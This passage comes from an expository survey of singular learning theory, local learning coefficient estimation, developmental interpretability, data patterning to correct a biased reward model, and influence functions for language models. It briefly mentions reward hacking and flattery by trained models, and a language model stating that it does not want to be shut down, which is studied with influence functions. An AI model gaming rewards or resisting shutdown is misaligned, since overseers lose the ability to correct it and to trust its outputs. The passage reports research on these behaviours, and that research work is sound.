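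From this they derive a steady state in which, if the learning rate is scaled to 1, the probability of a set of parameters is proportional to exp(−loss/*D*). The diffusion coefficient *D* depends on λ and *d*ₛ. This is a tempered posterior whose temperature differs between regions. SGD can therefore favour a region because it is easy to reach, even if the Bayesian posterior gives it less weight.

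The distance law fitted their late-training data well, with *r*² of 0.98 or more for the small language models and image classifiers they report. But the fit provides little evidence about the role of λ, because they obtained *d*ₛ by fitting the exponent and multiplying by 2λ, so data following any power law would have fitted equally well. They also checked the predicted inequality *d*ₛ ≤ λ, but with *d*ₛ computed this way, it holds whenever the exponent is at most ½, whatever the value of λ.

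A more direct test used many identical small networks trained on a toy dataset. Hennick and De Baerdemacker grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often SGD and SGLD landed in each. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions were almost the same, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean identical). However, the correction contains a free length scale, which they chose after examining how well different values fitted. They also used SGLD as a proxy for the true posterior.

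The theory assumes that batches are large and that SGD reaches an approximate steady state. It doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which is commonly used to train language models. So there is still no general proof that λ determines where a large network ends up after training.

### The objection from finite data

Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that even if training did sample from the posterior, Watanabe's formula could be badly wrong for real networks. He accepts the theorem, but it applies to a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. In the worst case, the amount of data needed for the formula to be accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

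The formula also depends on exact flatness. For example, if the excess loss is *u*⁴ + 0.0001*u*², λ is ½ because the quadratic term dominates near zero. But it dominates only when |*u*| is below 0.01, where the excess loss is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With a million examples, the quadratic term barely affects the tempered posterior, and λ̂ is close to ¼, the value for *u*⁴ alone. λ̂ approaches ½ only with many billions of examples.

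With one parameter this does no harm, since treating the loss as *u*⁴ gives good predictions at any realistic *n*. Vaintrob worries that a large network has directions with thresholds at every scale. His example is writing a large matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in each of its main directions. Watanabe's formula is informative if some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, most singular values shrink gradually, roughly like *i*^(−0.3) to *i*^(−0.5) for the *i*-th largest. At an exponent of −0.5, the hundredth is a tenth of the first and the ten-thousandth is a hundredth of it, and no gap separates large values from small ones. Vaintrob reports that cutting the list off at any point gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he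 only outlines the calculation.

His other example is a network that learns addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. According to an analysis he cites, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution. The leading part of the free energy comes from that distribution rather than from the volume around a singular point, and it isn't a rational number, whereas λ always is.

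Vaintrob still thinks λ̂ can be useful, because in physics the same quantity is a heat capacity, which is meaningful at any temperature and with any amount of data. He thinks much of the experimental work published as singular learning theory is good, but that it doesn't rely on singularities and shouldn't count as evidence for them. Researchers who only compare λ̂ between similar networks, as Lau and colleagues do for ResNet18, can accept most of this. The linear benchmark doesn't settle the dispute, because its solutions have exact ranks by construction and so belong to the case where Vaintrob expects the theory to work.

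### A test inside a language model

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at UCLA tested the estimator in a language model where they could compare it with independent evidence. Their paper, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints, or snapshots from its training. The model has 144 main components: 128 attention heads, which move information between words, and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position.

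The task was to close nested brackets of four types, as in ( [ ] ). At the end of training the model gave the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. The model ranked the correct bracket first among the four closing brackets in 86% of cases.

They first looked for the circuit behind this ability without measuring any geometry. They switched off components, traced the effects and identified 26 that work in five stages, from encoding each bracket to producing the answer. To check the result, they removed the part of the relevant components' signal that appeared to record which brackets were open. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, but stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random parts of the same size.

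Then they ran SGLD with the standard software settings, both on single components and on the whole model. The median chain moved the weights by three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size, and no chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. At each step, the loss moved the weights less than 1% as far as the noise did. In at least 21 of 24 conditions λ̂ was negative, because the chain had in effect trained the model further on the test brackets. Holding the chain in place would require a spring with *γ* of about 700,000, and at that strength the draws depend almost entirely on the spring rather than the loss.

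These results concern plain SGLD, not the RMSProp version that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. They still show that the standard procedure can fail completely in a language model, even though plain SGLD had given good estimates in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

Ji and colleagues therefore disturbed one component at a time by small amounts and kept only the draws that preserved the model's predictions. They measured loss as the divergence from the trained model's own predictions, so the trained parameters were an exact minimum. The Hessian of this loss is the Fisher information matrix, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. They compared this trace with each component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero.

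Changes in a component's Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in its causal effect. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. (A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of changes ranked in exactly the same order.) But replacing the component's own effect with the median effect of all 144 components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. The Fisher trace therefore mostly showed when causal effects were changing across the model, and was much less useful for identifying which component was responsible.

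### What λ adds to curvature

In theory, λ contains information that the Hessian lacks, as the losses *u*²*v*² and *u*⁴ illustrate. Ji and colleagues computed λ̂ for Pythia-1B from both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, which shows how much this information matters in that model. Inside the region where predictions stayed the same, the non-quadratic part of the loss typically accounted for about 0.03% of the estimate.

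This doesn't make λ̂ redundant, because counting constrained directions is different from measuring their total curvature. A component with one very steep direction can have the same Fisher trace as a component with a hundred gentle ones. When *nβ* is small relative to *γ*, λ̂ measures only the trace. At the setting used for the final checkpoint, λ̂ and the trace ranked components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. When *nβ* is large, λ̂ counts the constrained directions. The table shows how changes in each measure correlated with changes in causal effect.

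| Measure | With the component's own effect | With the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace (total curvature) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher (curvature when the component's output is scaled up or down) | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The count is much more specific to a component than the trace, and its correlation of 0.40 remains after adjustment for the trace. But it works worst for the 26 circuit components, where it would be most useful. The correlation among them was only 0.09, against 0.47 for the rest. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance mainly by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change how many there are. The gain Fisher does far better, which is unsurprising because switching a component off is the same as scaling its output to zero.

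The count also never leveled off at a value that one could call λ as *nβ*/*γ* rose. It would have done so if constrained and free directions were clearly separate. In Pythia-1B, the count rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in *nβ*/*γ* from ten thousand to a million, and faster beyond that, because the curvatures had no gap between large and small. Vaintrob described the same pattern for singular values.

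A finite estimate also depends on the choice of units, whereas Lau and colleagues proved that λ itself stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. When Ji and colleagues measured disturbances relative to the typical size of the weights, λ̂ at the final checkpoint had a rank correlation with causal effect of 0.64 on the artificial brackets and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. When they used a fixed absolute size instead, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56.

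Measuring components one at a time can also be misleading. The eight attention heads in the first layer partly duplicate one another, so switching them all off together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in that sum (0.71) but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03). Monitoring only individual components could therefore miss a mechanism that several of them share.

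An SGLD estimate can carry some information even when it comes from far outside the intended region. In a separate run over all the checkpoints, with an even weaker pull toward each checkpoint's weights, the estimate had a correlation of 0.46, after the same adjustments, with how well the distance to the last unclosed bracket could be read from the model's activations. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. A curve of λ̂ over training may therefore reflect what a network is learning over long stretches, even when its values are not estimates of λ and its small movements mean little.

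## Developmental interpretability: reading a network's structure from how it trains

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed developmental interpretability in 2023 to study networks by watching them train. They hypothesized that a network acquires its internal structure in stages, and that the local learning coefficient (LLC) changes from one stage to the next even when the loss curve looks smooth.

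The loss can hide a stage because it averages over many abilities. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 on one word in a thousand, the average falls by only 0.002. One well-studied ability is continuing a repeated phrase. Once a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", a model can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada". Transformers do this with an *induction circuit*. Attention heads in an early layer record which word came before each position, and *induction heads* in a later layer use this record to find what followed "Ada" last time and copy it.

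Catherine Olsson and colleagues tracked this development in 2022 by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token (word fragment) of a text with its loss on the 50th. The difference shows how much the model gains from the extra context. Barez and colleagues recount that this difference changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. The LLC is appealing because, unlike Olsson's measure, it doesn't require researchers to know in advance which ability to look for.

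### The first experiments

In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues studied a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with verifying Watanabe's phase transitions for Bayesian learning in small models, but still describes the link to SGD as a conjecture.

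Hoogland and colleagues then trained a transformer for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model had about three million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Its in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, developed in stages. Changes in the estimated LLC coincided with recognisable events, such as heads taking on specialised roles.

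In 2024 George Wang and others introduced the *refined LLC*, which varies the parameters of one head and holds all other parameters fixed. This gives each head its own curve, and the curves distinguished heads by role in models whose mechanisms were already known.

The main published reservation, from Barez and colleagues, is that researchers detected the transitions and matched them to known events only after training had finished. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, which a developer would need to do to stop a training run before a dangerous ability appears. Barez and colleagues say the same of nearly all research on early warning from network internals. They also describe the programme's primary goal as explanation rather than forecasting, and retrospective evidence is more useful for explanation.

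The meaning of a step in the curve is also uncertain. Aaditya Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that many heads can become induction-like gradually, and that their combined effect can produce an abrupt jump in ability. A sudden change in a whole-model measure therefore doesn't show that any one mechanism appeared suddenly.

It is also unclear whether the LLC is the right measure of the change. Researchers have since applied it and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But according to Ji and colleagues, no work at this scale had distinguished LLC estimates from the simpler Fisher information before their comparison on Pythia-1B.

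### Reinforcement learning and grokking

Two studies from 2026 start with the theory, then look at training. Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replaced the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's expected reward.

This raises a problem that ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't have, because the agent's own choices determine its data. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each recorded episode by the probability of its actions under the policy being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policy that produced them. Suppose an episode has two moves, to which the old policy gave probability 0.5 each and the new one gives 0.9 and 0.8. Its weight is therefore 0.72/0.25, or 2.88. The ratio uses only the policies'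 action probabilities, so one can calculate it without knowing how the environment works.

The resulting formula has the same form as Watanabe's, and its proof allows for episodes from different policies. It favours simple policies with high regret when data are scarce and more complex policies with low regret as data accumulate. Elliott and colleagues therefore predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would also move from simple to complex policies in stages.

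They tested this on an agent that looks for cheese in a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and otherwise it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply at each transition, as predicted. But the prediction was qualitative and did not specify these three policies or when the agent would adopt them.

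*Grokking* is a different kind of delayed change. A network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly does well. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied it in networks that learn clock-face addition and whose hidden units square their input. With *K* hidden units, *d* inputs and *p* outputs, the typical value of λ at a perfect solution is

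*K*(*d* + *p* − 1)/2,

up to a ceiling that depends on *d* and *p*. Each unit has *d* + *p* weights, but one direction is free because larger input weights can offset smaller output weights. For addition with seven numbers, *d* is 14 and *p* is 7, so 20 units give λ = 200.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for solutions that memorise and for solutions that use learned features. Both can fit the training data almost perfectly, and the theory then favours the one with the lower λ, which is the one that generalises. During training, estimated LLC curves tracked the onset of generalisation. But the formulas rank the solutions and do not predict when SGD will switch from one to the other. Cullen and colleagues warn against treating training time as the amount of data in Watanabe's formula, because grokking happens on a fixed dataset.

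The LLC rose as the cheese-seeking agent improved, whereas grokking takes a network to a solution with a lower LLC. Interpreting a rise or fall in the LLC therefore requires knowing how the loss or regret changed.

A theory of grokking that does not use the LLC has better predictive evidence. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in networks trained with a penalty on large weights as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. They predicted two new effects from this theory and then observed both. In *ungrokking*, a network that generalises goes back to memorising when training continues on a smaller dataset. In *semi-grokking*, the delayed improvement is only partial.

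### Susceptibilities

An LLC curve can indicate when something changed but not what the network learned. To find that out, researchers at Timaeus, an organisation working on this programme, measure how each part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. They call this response a *susceptibility*, after the quantity in physics that measures how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field. For one attention head and one token in its context, the procedure is:

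1. Draw many parameter settings near the trained ones, using the same kind of sampling as for the LLC.
2. For each draw, record how much the overall loss rises when only this head's parameters change.
3. Record the model's loss on the chosen token, minus its average loss on all tokens.
4. Compute the covariance between the two records and reverse its sign.

The existing draws are enough to calculate the answer without retraining. If the token's share of the data rises by a small amount *h*, the posterior probability of each draw changes by a factor of exp(−*nβh* × the number from step 3), so draws that predict the token well become more probable.

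Suppose half the draws have a head loss of 0.02 and a token loss 0.1 below average, and the other half have a head loss of 0.04 and a token loss 0.1 above average. The covariance is 0.001, so the susceptibility is −0.001. If *nβh* is 1, the weights of the two halves change by factors of 1.105 and 0.905, and the average head loss falls from 0.030 to 0.029, which matches the susceptibility. The head's refined LLC estimate is *nβ* times the average head loss, so a susceptibility measures how that estimate would change if the data changed.

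This response equals a covariance for both regular and singular models, and for any amount of data. Watanabe's theory comes in later, in the proof that susceptibilities estimated from a finite dataset approach the true ones, as *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains. Replacing the head's loss with the loss on a test example turns the same covariance into a Bayesian version of an influence function.

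### 510 clusters in a small language model

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (January 2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues applied this method to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens with their contexts from 13 parts of the Pile and computed every attention head's susceptibility to each token, which gave each token a list of numbers, one per head. After removing the response that all tokens shared, they linked each token to those with the most similar lists and searched for groups with few links to tokens outside the group. They set aside each group they examined and searched again, which eventually produced 510 clusters.

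The clusters often reflect how a token is used rather than which token it is. An asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They break the distribution of text into patterns and show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. The patterns can't be computed, because that would require the true probability of every continuation of every text, so the meaning of each cluster has to be interpreted afterwards. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters,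 most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members.

As a check, they compared the clusters with features found by *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. The features came from Pythia-70M, a model five times as large, because suitable ones weren't available for Pythia-14M. To match, a feature only had to be unusually active on a cluster's tokens. Some clusters consist of a single repeated token, so a feature that merely detects that token could match them.

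In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues used a simpler method that clusters tokens by the gradients of their losses and requires no sampling from a posterior. Gordon and colleagues discuss the similarity but compare their method numerically only with the autoencoders, so it remains unclear how much the sampling adds.

The 510 groups also stayed clustered when Gordon and colleagues recomputed susceptibilities in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched for clusters from scratch in larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models probably respond to more patterns, so the method seems to lose resolution as models grow. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, and that responses to many patterns may become hard to distinguish.

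### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network's structure. Wang and Murfet's method, *patterning*, does the reverse and finds data that would produce a desired structure. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each structural quantity and a column for each training example. A small change *dh* in the weights of the examples then changes the structure by χ *dh*, up to a constant. The pseudoinverse of χ, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, gives the smallest reweighting that achieves a desired change. With a single target quantity, the change in each example's weight is proportional to its susceptibility.

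Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter transformer. One of the main directions of variation in its susceptibilities linked repeated phrases in the data to the induction heads. They multiplied the weight of the tokens most strongly associated with this direction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher multipliers made them form earlier, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one.

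Wang and Murfet had predicted the direction of these effects, but anyone who knew what induction heads do could have predicted that removing repeated phrases would prevent the heads from forming. The experiment compares different strengths of the same reweighting, so it doesn't test whether patterning works better than a simple rule that finds repeated phrases.

Wang and Murfet's experiment on networks that classify bracket strings, either by nesting or by counting, is more informative because the relevant examples are less obvious. They looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other's, and generated more like them. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, which only the nesting rule rejects.

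| Training data | Intended effect on LLC | Measured effect on LLC | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | Raise it for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Raise it for counting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 49.7% |

Both datasets shifted training in the desired direction, but the "almost equal" strings did so by a different mechanism than planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes.

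### Correcting a biased reward model

Reward models often give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. In open datasets of human comparisons, people choose the longer answer 56–63% of the time, and models trained on these datasets amplify this modest tendency. In the closest test so far on a practical alignment problem, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

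Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. In its Easy split the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. They estimated how each of 74,508 training comparisons affected the loss on the three splits, then solved for weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the other two. About 5% of the comparisons received negative weights, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected answers before retraining the model. A second version used 15 targets, one for each split in each of five subject areas.

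| Accuracy (%) | Original | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Average of the splits | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 (a separate benchmark) | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. It did not get better at judging content, since accuracy fell slightly on the Normal split and on RewardBench 2.

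The change also had a side effect on safety. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and should be answered. On the Easy split of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues suspected 2,112 training comparisons in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. Patterning had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. When they reset all 2,112 weights to 1, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on the Hard split remained. The version with 15 targets largely avoided the problem, but its score on RewardBench 2 fell more.

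Reweighting by length alone did far worse than patterning. It overcorrected, leaving Hard accuracy above Easy accuracy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more. But SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, raised a different model's accuracy on the Hard split by up to 13.2 points without any retraining. Patterning gained 14.2 points, but estimating the susceptibilities alone took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. Collecting far more data works better still. A Skywork reward model of similar size, trained on a pool of 40 million comparisons, scores 93.5% on the Hard split.

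Some of the work can be reused across models, because the same weights improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain was only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

Wang and colleagues took the direction of the reweighting from the theory but chose its strength by trying several values. At the strength they used, the formula calls for changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where a linear approximation is reliable. They therefore treat the method's success at this strength as an empirical finding. The test was also not fully independent, because they used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings.

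Their experiments stop at the reward model, so they don't show whether a language model trained on the corrected scores would behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest targeting the trained language model's behaviour directly, including *reward hacking*, where a model earns high scores without doing what people want. They expect reward hacking and flattery to be harder to specify than a preference for long answers, because both are harder to separate from signs of real quality.

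## Influence functions from robust statistics to large language models

Patterning depends on estimates of how each training example affects a model. Statisticians derived a simpler, non-Bayesian estimate of this kind in the 1970s and often tried it on datasets with fewer than 30 observations.

### Two uses for one derivative

In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied how sensitive a statistical method is to small departures from its assumptions, such as a few wrong values. He treated an estimator as a function of the data's distribution and took its first derivative, called the influence function. It gives the rate at which the estimate moves as a tiny share of the data shifts to some value *x*. For the mean, the influence function equals *x* minus the mean, so one extreme value can move the mean by any amount, but for the median it is bounded. If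 a clerk recording the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 types 1,000 instead of 10, the mean rises from 4 to 202, while the median stays at 3.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to find the observations on which one particular regression depends. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, is

*D* = (*t*²/*p*) × *v*/(1 − *v*).

Here *p* is the number of parameters, and *t* is the error in fitting the observation, divided by its standard error. The *leverage* *v* lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the observation's inputs are unusual. Cook tried the measure on a regression of US employment from 1947 to 1962 on six economic variables. The model fitted 1956 worst, but *D* was only 0.23 for that year. The highest *D* was 0.61, for 1951, the first full year of the Korean War.

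Cook (1986) later suggested that Hampel's derivative might hinder more than help for this purpose, because it depends on the true distribution behind the data. Machine learning researchers have kept the name "influence function", but they ask how one training example affected one model, which is closer to Cook's question.

### Deriving the formula

Let *R*(θ) be the average loss over *n* training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. If the weight of one example *z* falls by a small amount ε, the new best parameters θ̂(ε) minimise *R*(θ) − ε*L*(*z*, θ), where *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

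∇*R*(θ̂(ε)) − ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

*H* × (dθ̂/dε) − ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0,

where *H* is the Hessian of the average loss. Solving for the derivative gives the formula:

change in parameters ≈ ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

This technique is called implicit differentiation. It shows how the solution of an equation moves without solving the equation again. Each example has weight 1/*n* in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = 1/*n*. The chain rule then gives the effect on the loss for a test example:

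change in test loss ≈ ε∇*L*(test)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

If the result is positive, removing *z* makes the test loss worse, so *z* was helpful.

The formula can be checked on the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The mean, 4, is the θ that minimises the average of ½(*z* − θ)². The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula therefore predicts that removing 10 will shift the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The actual shift is −1.5, because the mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5.

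The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss with all five numbers present, and removing one takes away a fifth of that curvature. Dividing −1.2 by 0.8 gives exactly −1.5. Cook's factor 1 − *v* makes the same correction, since each number here has a leverage of 1/5. With 100,000 numbers the error would be negligible. But in a regression, an observation with very unusual inputs can have a leverage of 0.9 even in a large dataset, and the formula would give only a tenth of the true change.

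Errors in size matter less if one only wants to rank the examples. Here the formula underestimates the effect of removing each of the five numbers by 20%, so it ranks them correctly. The test loss is also curved, which adds a further error. For a new observation of 5, the formula predicts that removing 10 will raise the loss by 1.2, but the loss rises by 2.625.

### Why convexity and a unique optimum matter

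The derivation assumes that *H* has an inverse and that training finds a single best θ̂, which moves smoothly as the weights change. Both assumptions hold if the loss is shaped like a bowl, with positive curvature in every direction.

The two-parameter network, which multiplies its input by *u* and *v*, violates both conditions because its loss is flat along the curve *uv* = 2. If removing an example lowers the best product to 1.9, the optimum becomes the curve *uv* = 1.9, and the formula does not determine which point on it the parameters should move to. The zero determinant that invalidates the BIC for singular models also invalidates the classical influence function.

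When training stops before reaching a minimum, the loss can have negative curvature in some directions, which reverses the sign of the formula's prediction in those directions. The formula can then imply that giving an example more weight makes the model worse at that example.

### Koh and Liang bring the method to machine learning

Machine learning researchers made little use of influence functions before 2017. That year, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, by Koh and Liang at Stanford, used them to find the training examples most responsible for a given prediction.

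Koh and Liang first had to avoid computing *H*, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. They used a method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994, which multiplies *H* by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without computing *H* itself. This let them find *s* = *H*⁻¹*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the test loss. One way is to start with *s* = *g* and repeatedly replace *s* with *g* + *s* − *Hs*. If *H* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which approach the answer of 2. Each step can estimate *Hs* from a single random training example. Once *s* is known, its product with each training example's gradient gives that example's influence, so the slow calculation of *s* is needed only once for the whole training set.

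They compared the predictions with leave-one-out retraining for three kinds of model, all trained on images of handwritten digits.

| Model | Departure from the assumptions | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | None | Close match |
| Support vector machine (another linear classifier) | The loss has a kink | Large overestimates; correlation of 0.95 after smoothing the kink |
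| Convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters | Not convex, and training had not converged | Correlation of 0.86 with damping |

*Damping* adds a constant, here 0.01, to the curvature in every direction. This has the same effect as penalizing distance from the trained parameters, as the spring in the LLC estimator does. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, the inverse would multiply the gradient by 10,000 without damping and by about 99 with it.

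The neural network result is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. After removing an example, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from random ones. Their comparison therefore doesn't account for the possibility that training from scratch would reach a different solution.

Koh and Liang also used the method to find faults in data. They trained a logistic regression on records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned, but Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model then made errors on many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients,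 since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

In another experiment, they used influence to work out how to alter training images imperceptibly so that a classifier of dogs and fish would misclassify a chosen test image. Altering one of the 1,800 training images caused the error for 57% of the 591 test images, and altering ten caused it for all but one. They confirmed these effects by retraining the model after each change. However, they trained only the top layer of a large network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. Like the hospital example, this shows that the method works when the loss is convex, but it provides little evidence about networks trained in full.

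### The inverse-Hessian problem in language models

The largest model anyone had applied influence functions to by 2022 was an image model with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) extended them to four of Anthropic's language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For example, they wanted to know whether a model's statement that it does not want to be shut down repeats passages from its training data or results from something more sophisticated.

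Each *query* consists of a prompt and a completion. The influence of a training passage is the predicted increase in the log-probability of the completion if the training data contained one more copy of the passage. An influence of 1 means the completion would become *e* (about 2.7) times as likely, and an influence of 0.1 means it would become about 10% more likely.

The Hessian of the largest model would have almost 3 × 10²¹ entries. It might also lack an inverse or have negative curvature in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature, and with damping it always has an inverse. For these models it equals the Fisher information matrix.

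The step-by-step calculation that Koh and Liang had used was still too slow. It can take thousands of steps, each at least as expensive as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead built an approximation of the whole matrix that is easy to invert. They used a method called *eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature* (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. It works as follows:

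1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
2. Split each layer's matrix into two factors. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. If the two are statistically independent, one matrix *A* of average products of inputs and another matrix *S* of average products of output gradients are enough to reconstruct the layer's matrix.
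3. Compute the eigenvectors of *A* and *S*. Together they define a set of directions in the layer's parameter space.
4. Measure the curvature in each direction by averaging the squares of the gradients along it.
5. To apply the inverse to a query's gradient, express the gradient in these directions, divide each component by the curvature plus damping, and convert back.

The second step saves most of the memory. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full matrix would have 16 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* together have 17 million.

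The fourth step is the eigenvalue correction. The older method, K-FAC, multiplies an eigenvalue of *A* by an eigenvalue of *S*, which is inaccurate if inputs and output gradients are related. Suppose a layer has one input and one output. Half the time the input is 2 and the output gradient is 1, and otherwise both are 0. Their average squares are 2 and 0.5, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as 1. The actual gradient is the input times the output gradient, and its average square is 2.

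The correction is particularly useful for language models, because the gradient for a passage is a sum over all its tokens. If the tokens' gradients are independent, the curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If they are identical, it grows with the square of that number, so for a 512-token passage it is 512 times as large as in the independent case. The actual curvature is between these two extremes and varies with direction. Grosse and colleagues computed *A* and *S* as if tokens were independent, then used the summed gradients to measure the curvature in each direction.

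Retraining the models to check the results would have taken too much compute. Earlier work had also found that influence functions match retraining poorly in neural networks, so Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with the *proximal Bregman response function*, which describes a more local change around the trained parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the step-by-step method and at least ten times as fast. Both were more accurate than multiplying the two gradients without *H*. The largest model in this comparison had 810 million parameters, so the accuracy of the estimates for the 52-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

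### Searching the training data

Once the inverse was solved, most of the remaining compute went into calculating a gradient for every training passage. Doing this once would take as much compute as training the model, and a naive search would repeat it for every query.

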